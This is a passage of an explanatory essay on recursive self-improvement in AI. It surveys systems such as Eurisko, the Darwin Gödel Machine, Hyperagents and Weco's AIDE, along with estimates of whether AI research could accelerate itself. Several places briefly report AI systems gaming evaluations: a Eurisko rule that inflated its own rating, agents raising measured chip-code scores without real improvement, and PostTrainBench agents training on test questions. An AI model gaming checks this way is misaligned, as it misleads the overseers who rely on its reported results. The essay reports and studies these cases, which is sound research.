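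AM could add concepts but couldn't change its rules. Lenat thought it had stalled because rules that suited sets did not suit numbers, so he wrote Eurisko, which stored its rules in the same form as its concepts and could therefore revise them. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, and another that won the following year under changed rules. Lenat checked and guided its work, and gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. But some of Eurisko's new rules were useless or harmful, including one that got a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries.

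In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had worked at first because its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language close to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. For example, one program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then comparing the rest in the same way. If AM deleted the comparison of first items, the program tested only whether the lists were equally long, which is a step towards the idea of number. As AM moved further from its starting concepts, its definitions got longer and random changes rarely made sense. Eurisko's rules were longer still, and Lenat had to redesign the language they were written in before small changes became useful again.

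Lenat never ran Eurisko with its rule-changing switched off, so we can't tell from its history how much that ability contributed. Lenat and Brown's account suggests the ability was not enough because a person still had to rewrite the language the rules were written in whenever Eurisko ran out of useful changes it could make.

### Libraries of solutions

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, extends its own programming language. It first searches for short programs that solve a set of problems. It then looks for pieces the solutions share and adds them to the language as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new problem will need, and repeats the cycle.

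In one run, DreamCoder built up a library of functions that let it find, within ten minutes, a short program that sorts a list of numbers. The same program in the original language needs 32 function calls, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years. On text-editing problems that DreamCoder had not trained on, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. Versions without the library or without the neural network generally solved fewer problems than the full system.

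A library can also slow a search down. If a language has ten functions and a program needs twelve calls, there are 10^12 sequences to try. If the library adds ten functions that shorten the program to five calls, there are only 20^5 sequences, or 3.2 million. But if none of the new functions helps, there are 20^12 sequences, about 4,000 times as many as without the library. The neural network helps by steering the search away from functions unlikely to matter.

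Voyager, a 2023 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, plays the video game Minecraft using a library of programs it has written. A language model, GPT-4, proposes a task suited to the player's situation and writes a program to carry it out. Voyager runs the program, sends any errors back to GPT-4, and uses GPT-4 to check whether the task succeeded. It adds programs that work to the library and retrieves the most relevant ones to help with new tasks.

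Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds. Without its library, it began to level off in the later rounds. The researchers then put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With the library from the old world, it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds for each task and succeeded every time. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. The library saved between about a fifth and a half of the rounds, which is a useful but limited gain. Voyager's way of choosing tasks and writing programs stayed the same throughout. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) similarly points out that systems of this kind don't rewrite the machinery they use to improve.

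In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two AI systems that store pieces of mathematics for reuse, and found that both very rarely reused them. One of the systems, LEGO-Prover, had accumulated more than 20,000 proven statements and other skills. The gains seemed to come instead from letting the model correct its mistakes, or from taking the most common of several answers. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, its advantage disappeared once the researchers took the amount of computation into account.

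Comparing a system with and without a library can be seriously misleading, because maintaining the library can give the model more attempts at each problem. The comparison is fair only if both versions have the same budget. Counting how often later solutions use earlier ones also helps.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built a very small self-rewriting loop called the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for several new versions of another program, tests them and returns the best. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, and ran each new version on its own code for a handful of rounds.

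According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, even though the loop was the same. GPT-4's changes helped on average, while the weaker models' mistakes made the next improver worse. This is like the two sides of the threshold in Fermi's pile, except that rewriting the improver could not make the language model itself stronger.

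Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a much longer version of the loop. They started with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model read the record of a task the agent had failed and proposed a new feature. The agent then added the feature to its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, it went into the archive.

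After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. Among other changes, the system had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The table compares the full system with versions that lacked one part. Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages.

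| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the run without self-application, in which improved agents were never used to make further improvements. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Removing the archive reduced the gains much more. Without it, the system had to build on its latest version, so one bad edit could spoil all the later ones.

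### Did better agents make better edits?

The full system may have gained more because its agents got better at improving agents. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) checked this using the experiment's public logs and found no sign of it. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. Edits by better agents did not raise scores more than edits by weaker ones, and the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

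He also tested whether the agents learned from the failures they were shown. The system had picked those failures at random, so if the agents learned from them, each edit should have fixed the failure it responded to more often than the agent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the agents fixed 8.3 percent of the failures they were shown and 11.6 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

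Scores could rise even if the edits were undirected, because the system kept a varied archive and built on its best agents. In simulations where some edits helped and others harmed, with no effect on average, the best agent typically reached 51 percent on SWE-bench, almost exactly the real result. The simulations don't prove that the real edits were undirected, but they show that selection could have been enough to produce that result.

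The simulated runs also cast doubt on the 11-point gap between the full system and the version without self-application. Ninety percent of them ended between 37 and 65 percent for the full system, and between 31 and 59 percent for the other version. With ranges that wide, one run of each is weak evidence of which method is better.

Self-editing had one clear benefit, which was that it kept the process going. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working agent, and the rate rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second. When the first agent did all the editing, its success rate fell from 42 to 23 percent, perhaps because the code it had to edit looked less and less like its own. But as He points out, this kind of gain has a limit, because an agent that starts with a 43 percent success rate can become at most 2.3 times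 as reliable.

In separate experiments, He had small language models revise their own written instructions. When the instructions contained errors He had planted, revisions raised the model's score by 5.4 points on average. When they contained none, revisions lowered it by 19 points, often by altering the line that set the length and format of answers. When He later protected that line, most of the damage disappeared, but the error-free instructions still didn't improve. Self-revision seems to help as long as there are identifiable faults to fix.

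### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving a coding agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) mentions a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. Few systems deal with this by changing the improvement process itself, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in virtual or physical worlds.

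In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built agents with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts, including itself. They ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to move. The final agents predicted 71 percent of the acceptance decisions correctly, compared with a median score of zero when the rewriting part could not be changed.

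That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the frozen rewriter usually failed to fix this. On the robot task, where the format was less of an obstacle, the full system scored 0.372 and the frozen version 0.213.

In the next, more informative test, the researchers froze rewriters that had developed on those two jobs and had them build agents for a new one, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these rewriters produced agents that scored 0.62, even when they started from the original task agent. The original rewriter's agents scored zero. The experienced rewriters had learned to keep notes on what had worked and to track scores across rounds, which also helped in the unfamiliar subject.

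This is good evidence that a program can become better at improving programs. But when the researchers let the rewriters keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise the level it reached. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

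Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct test so far in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which makes an AI research agent called AIDE. Their system had AIDE rewrite a simpler research agent and gave each new version a fixed budget to work on a set of AI research tasks. The system kept a new version if it beat the best earlier one on data that the agents could not see. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by AIDE itself, which people had developed over two years.

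Until then, the same human-designed agent had done all the rewriting, so the improved agents had played no part in making further improvements. The researchers then ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with AIDE. Each led three 50-step runs from the same starting point. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for AIDE. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell whether it was really faster, but more would have been too expensive.

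### How the curves level off

If self-application sped up discovery, improvements of similar size should arrive closer together over time. The seven successful rewrites of Weco's agent came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and showed no sign of shrinking. Since the same agent did all the rewriting, we should expect steady or slowing progress from that run. In the ignition test, where the rewriter had improved, its average score levelled off after about 20 steps.

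Three other runs also do not show acceleration. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores rose over 80 rounds, but the average edit became less useful. Voyager was still finding new items when its run ended, but its game has a fixed set of items. The Self-Taught Optimizer ran for too few rounds to tell whether its progress was accelerating.

Scores with a maximum can hide acceleration, because an agent that improves at an increasing rate may still gain fewer points as it nears the maximum. Zhang and colleagues rightly make this point about their mathematics grader. It applies less to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose best agent still failed half of the SWE-bench tasks.

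Gains carried over unevenly to other tasks and models. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its best SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent helped other models very little, raising one from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and another from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues still count these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise across models.

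Weco's final agent did at least as well as AIDE on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything it had practised. But an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark. The final agent also cheated less on a test of writing faster code for chips. It raised its measured score without a matching real improvement in 32 percent of cases, down from 55 percent for the first agent.

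Other studies found less carry-over. All these systems improve a model's scaffolding, also called a harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in many settings a large share of the gains from such improvements came from fitting the test too closely or from using more computing when answering. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared evolved harnesses with simply spending the same budget on more computing when answering. According to *Dalek*, the evolved harnesses did not consistently do better and carried over poorly to new tasks. Weco gave each agent a fixed budget, so extra computing is unlikely to explain its results.

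*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers a general explanation for the levelling off. It argues that self-revision must level off if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. Lenat and Brown concluded something similar about AM. The paper adds the hypothesis that rewriting the scaffolding can enlarge the set even while the model stays the same, and proposes testing this by varying only the scaffolding.

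### Agents that speed up AI training

Better scaffolding improves a model's results, but the largest gains in AI have come from training better models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, affects training directly. It uses Google's Gemini models to generate changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and bases further changes on the best versions.

AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of low-level code used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini, Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. But it would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. They also switched off parts of the system, including the reuse of earlier programs,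 and got worse results on the problems they tested. That shows that building on earlier solutions helped, but nobody has published a comparison of Gemini models trained with and without AlphaEvolve's help.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an AI agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. The agent changed the code, trained the model for five minutes, kept the change if the model improved, and repeated. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. These changes also worked on a larger model, where they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11 percent.

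According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. As a rough comparison, an 11 percent cut would take about six weeks at that pace, and the agent achieved one in two days. However, most of its changes were small adjustments to existing settings, and far fewer people had worked on the code than on the most heavily optimised programs.

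The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible, is a harder test. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. Researchers later gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. Two older models' apparent gains disappeared when the researchers timed the code again. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real speedups of about 1.5 and 1 percent in runs of up to five days.

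Human contestants had been getting a 1 percent speedup for very roughly $2,500 of labour. At that rate, each agent spent thousands of dollars on work that people would have done for about $2,500 to $4,000. Up to that point, the agents' returns followed a familiar pattern, in which each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar extra speedup. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of their changes but found most of them unoriginal. The agents spent most of the money on experiments, which they ran wastefully, so better scaffolding would probably lower the cost. Stronger models have also appeared since.

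Another 2026 test, PostTrainBench, covers a later stage of development. Each agent starts with a language model that has had only its first stage of training, and has ten hours on one graphics chip to make it good at a particular benchmark. When the test appeared in March, the best agent's models scored 23 percent on average, compared with 51 percent for the versions released by the models' developers. But an agent could beat the developers on a single narrow skill. One raised a small Google model to 89 percent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions. Anthropic runs a related test of how much its models can speed up training code.

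None of these agents used its own discoveries during the experiment. Karpathy's agent made a small model train faster, but the agent itself ran on a different, much larger model. The results show how much an agent can contribute to one round of improvement. To test whether discoveries accelerate, a developer would have to build an agent's discoveries into its successor and then measure whether the successor finds more.

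### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent working on an algorithm to a robot picking apples. It picks quickly and cheaply, but it can reach only the lower part of the tree. People pick more slowly and can reach all of it. In the equation

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

λ is now the share of apples within the robot's reach (unlike the λ in Jones's equation), x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high ones, which only people can pick.

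Suppose the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples and, for the same money, searches ten times as fast as a person (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000). The table shows how much of the whole tree each would pick alone.

| Spending | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| $3,000 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| $4,000 | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

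The agent makes more progress than the person at first, but the person overtakes it at about $3,400 of spending. The cheapest plan is to spend about $1,350 on the agent and everything after that on people, because by then the agent has found most of the improvements it can. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional would in somewhere between a week and a month. A second run of the same agent adds very little.

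Here, each new, stronger agent causes a jump, after which people go on improving the algorithm at the same proportional rate as before. If companies release new AI models often enough, the jumps merge into a smooth curve. By contrast, in the models where AI multiplies every researcher's output, progress speeds up permanently.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives some support for the sharp limit on reach. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. The NanoGPT runs fit this pattern less well, because the better agents kept making some progress as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. The model also ignores that a person's discovery may create new low apples, such as the settings of a new training method, which an agent can then tune. If that happens often, agents could speed up human research for much longer than the model suggests.

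Cunningham and Shetty then let the robot grow by eating the apples, so the next generation's reach depends on how many apples people and robots have picked so far. Progress sustains itself without people only if the apples just above the robot's current reach are dense enough. If reaching one centimetre higher yields enough apples for the next robot to reach another 1.2 centimetres, the gains keep growing. If it yields enough for only another 0.8 centimetres, the gains shrink, and growth stops at five centimetres in total, including the first.

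Whether enough improvements are within reach for discoveries to accelerate probably varies between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolding, because testing a change there costs little. They expect more difficulty with the first stage of training, where it can be expensive to find out whether a change still works in a larger model. The self-rewriting experiments all worked on prompts and scaffolding and left the underlying model unchanged.

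## Estimates of the returns to research in software and AI

The agents in those experiments worked for a few weeks at most. People have been improving algorithms for decades, so we can roughly estimate r, the returns to research effort, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In the simplest model of fully automated research, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

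If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose the compute needed for a task halves every nine months, while the number of researchers doubles every year. In three years, efficiency doubles four times and the number of researchers doubles three times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.3.

### Estimates by field

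In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, survey ways of making such estimates. They treat the simple division as a rough guide. When they have a detailed record of progress, they fit Jones's equation to it and allow for random ups and downs. One record covers Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. It shows how much less computing each version needs to play as well as an earlier one. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. They estimate r at about 0.83 for chess.

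For most fields, the three researchers have only an average rate of improvement, so they start with a wide range of plausible values and use the data to narrow it. Their central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

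Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used a similar method and measured research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The table gives ranges for some of these estimates, using 95 percent intervals for chess and 90 percent intervals for the rest.

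| Field | Year of estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Another 2025 estimate for computer vision, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, has a central value of 1.2 and runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought also looked at algorithms in general. The typical kind of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. That would put r at about 4, though Forethought warns against trusting the figure much. Its overall range for AI software was 1 to 4, which assumes that improvements made after the main training run might double r, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave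 out, might double it again. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 if compute stops growing. These adjustments are guesses, and they are as large as most of the differences between fields.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's central values to calculate how fast AI would advance if research were fully automated and nothing else slowed progress. The pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

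### Why the ranges are so wide

Some of the uncertainty comes from the measure of progress. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the growth rate of compute efficiency by that of staff gives an r of about 1.1 for the central estimate, 2.1 for the fast end of the interval and 0.7 for the slow end. The calculation assumes steady progress, but models trained to reason at length may have sped it up.

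Deciding whose research to count is also hard. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, but the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses an idea that came partly from computer vision. If they counted only staff at AI companies, they would miss academics whose work those companies use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But academic ideas may matter less if they haven't been shown to work in the largest models.

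The choice of whom to count matters most in young specialties. Suppose a specialty grows from 10 people to 160 while the wider field around it grows from 1,000 to 4,000, and efficiency doubles four times. Then r is 1 if only the specialists contributed and 2 if the whole field did.

Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than an equation in which effort has no effect. When efficiency and effort both rise smoothly for years, the data can't show how much one depends on the other. Some fits imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call that unrealistic, but hope that r, a ratio, is more reliable than the separate numbers used to calculate it.

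### When compute grew as well

AI companies expanded their computing power even faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If staff were the only input, the growth in staff and efficiency would give an r of about 1.3.

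OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill take compute to be two-thirds of research spending and weight the two growth rates accordingly. By this measure, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers r to about 0.96. An estimate based on headcount alone is higher because it omits the growth in compute, which may have produced some of the progress.

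A second correction applies to the future. Suppose research effort equals compute to the power of two-thirds times labour to the power of one-third. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the chips stay the same, effort rises by only 26 percent. We then have to divide r by three to find out whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. The central estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of the range for language models drops from 3.21 to only 1.07.

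This is a serious problem for the argument that better software alone could sustain an explosion. But the formula assumes that the balance between compute and labour matters in the same way however lopsided it gets, and we can infer little from a company with thousands of researchers about one with the equivalent of millions.

### Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. The elasticity is 1 if a company doubles its compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. The formula with powers of one-third and two-thirds also implies an elasticity of 1. Extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above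 1, but they increasingly have to wait for experiments if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as total research compute, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a halving in the relative price of compute was associated with about six times as much compute per employee. That would make compute and employees good substitutes, and progress on fixed hardware would accelerate if r were above 1.

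They then replaced total compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute got much cheaper over the decade, but models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so a million extra AI researchers with no extra experiments would add nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

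Both estimates have obvious weaknesses. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero, but it should have stayed the same if total compute were the right measure. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

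Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. An error in the one-third ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The version with large experiments addresses the better question but relies on worse data.

Forethought argues that AI researchers could get by with smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not remove the compute bottleneck. A company can run a thousand small experiments instead of one large one, but the number of experiments still stops growing when its hardware stops growing. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have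 to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

More efficient algorithms may not help much either. They make each experiment cheaper, but they also allow a larger frontier model for the same money, so an experiment close to the frontier model's size costs as much as before. Forethought hopes that researchers might one day train something like GPT-3 on a laptop, but such experiments would help only if their results carried over to the best models of the time.

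Forethought also expects abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment, by catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the result is clear. That labour could also shift towards scaffolding and prompting, where tests need little compute. This is plausible, but the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun ran their experiments wastefully.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

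### Improvements that need large models

Some improvements help large models far more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700 to that gain, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6.

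Suppose a new design cuts the compute that a small model needs by a factor of 2, and the compute that a very large model needs by a factor of 20. A company that adopts the design and then moves from small models to very large ones will seem to make another tenfold gain in algorithms without any new discovery. Estimates of r count such gains as results of research, although much of the gain comes from the growth in compute.

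If we count only the gains that don't depend on scale, efficiency rose by about 9 percent a year, and dividing by the growth in staff puts r at about 0.1. That is too low for an AI company whose hardware stopped growing, because the company would still have enormous computers and could look for new methods that work well at that size. But it would lose the automatic gains from using known methods at ever larger scales, so Gundlach and colleagues warn that a slowdown in compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

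The finding also weakens the case for small experiments, because an innovation that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in a small one. Researchers with little compute could easily discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence but explain it differently. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would use it well. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If that is right, the past bias towards large scale came from what researchers were looking for, and they might still find methods that work well at small scale. Nobody has tested how much they would find if they looked for such methods.

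### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these estimates to check whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has typically raised a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assumed that multiplying efficiency by the same factor has the same effect.

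They set r at 1, since efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. Acceleration sustains itself only if r times 6.5 times the proportional gain in research effort from one ECI point is greater than 1. With r at 1, the gain per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

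The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, this is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent, per point.

If efficiency triples, a model's score rises by about 7 points. At the threshold, that 7-point rise would also triple research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. At 9 percent a point, the same rise increases research effort by only about 85 percent, so efficiency growth would slow unless more people or chips made up the difference. To reach the threshold over the whole 16 points, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

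The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. Throughout the table, research inputs triple each year. Only the gain in efficiency varies, and its values are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
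| 3-fold | Main training run | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the figure is right, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough.

The 9 percent is also uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point instead of 9. The survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points were measured with a different model. The calculation also assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth the same as an equal gain in compute, and Gundlach and colleagues'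 results cast doubt on that.

But the 9 percent figure may understate the recent gain per point, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because early models could hardly help with research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point over that stretch would be about 17 percent, just above the threshold.

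Spending offers another way to estimate the gain. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, a point raises total research effort by that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If that share were one half, a point would add 7.5 to 15 percent. No company has published its share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share is probably rising quickly from a low level.

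Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close to it. The calibration is consistent with that view, but its inputs are too uncertain to rule out that some company has already passed the threshold or that all of them are still far below it.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The ECI calibration treats capability as a single score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separately estimates how quickly AI takes on new research tasks and how quickly it becomes more efficient at the ones it can already do. In its model, acceleration sustains itself only if both happen fast enough. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace. If AI takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and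 there are no extra AI researchers to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, the central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight in this estimate goes to the decline in the compute needed to run models, because that compute determines how many AI researchers a company can have. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half of the weight. One of these, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for gains that don't depend on scale, is very low, and without it the central estimate would be about 1.26.

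The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs. It also estimates how research time divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

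The 60 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When the paper includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability estimate falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Capability still looks less likely than efficiency to hold back acceleration, but by a smaller margin than the estimates of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency suggest.

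The paper then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency improved too slowly. The paper warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If large experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the true chance of an explosion is lower.

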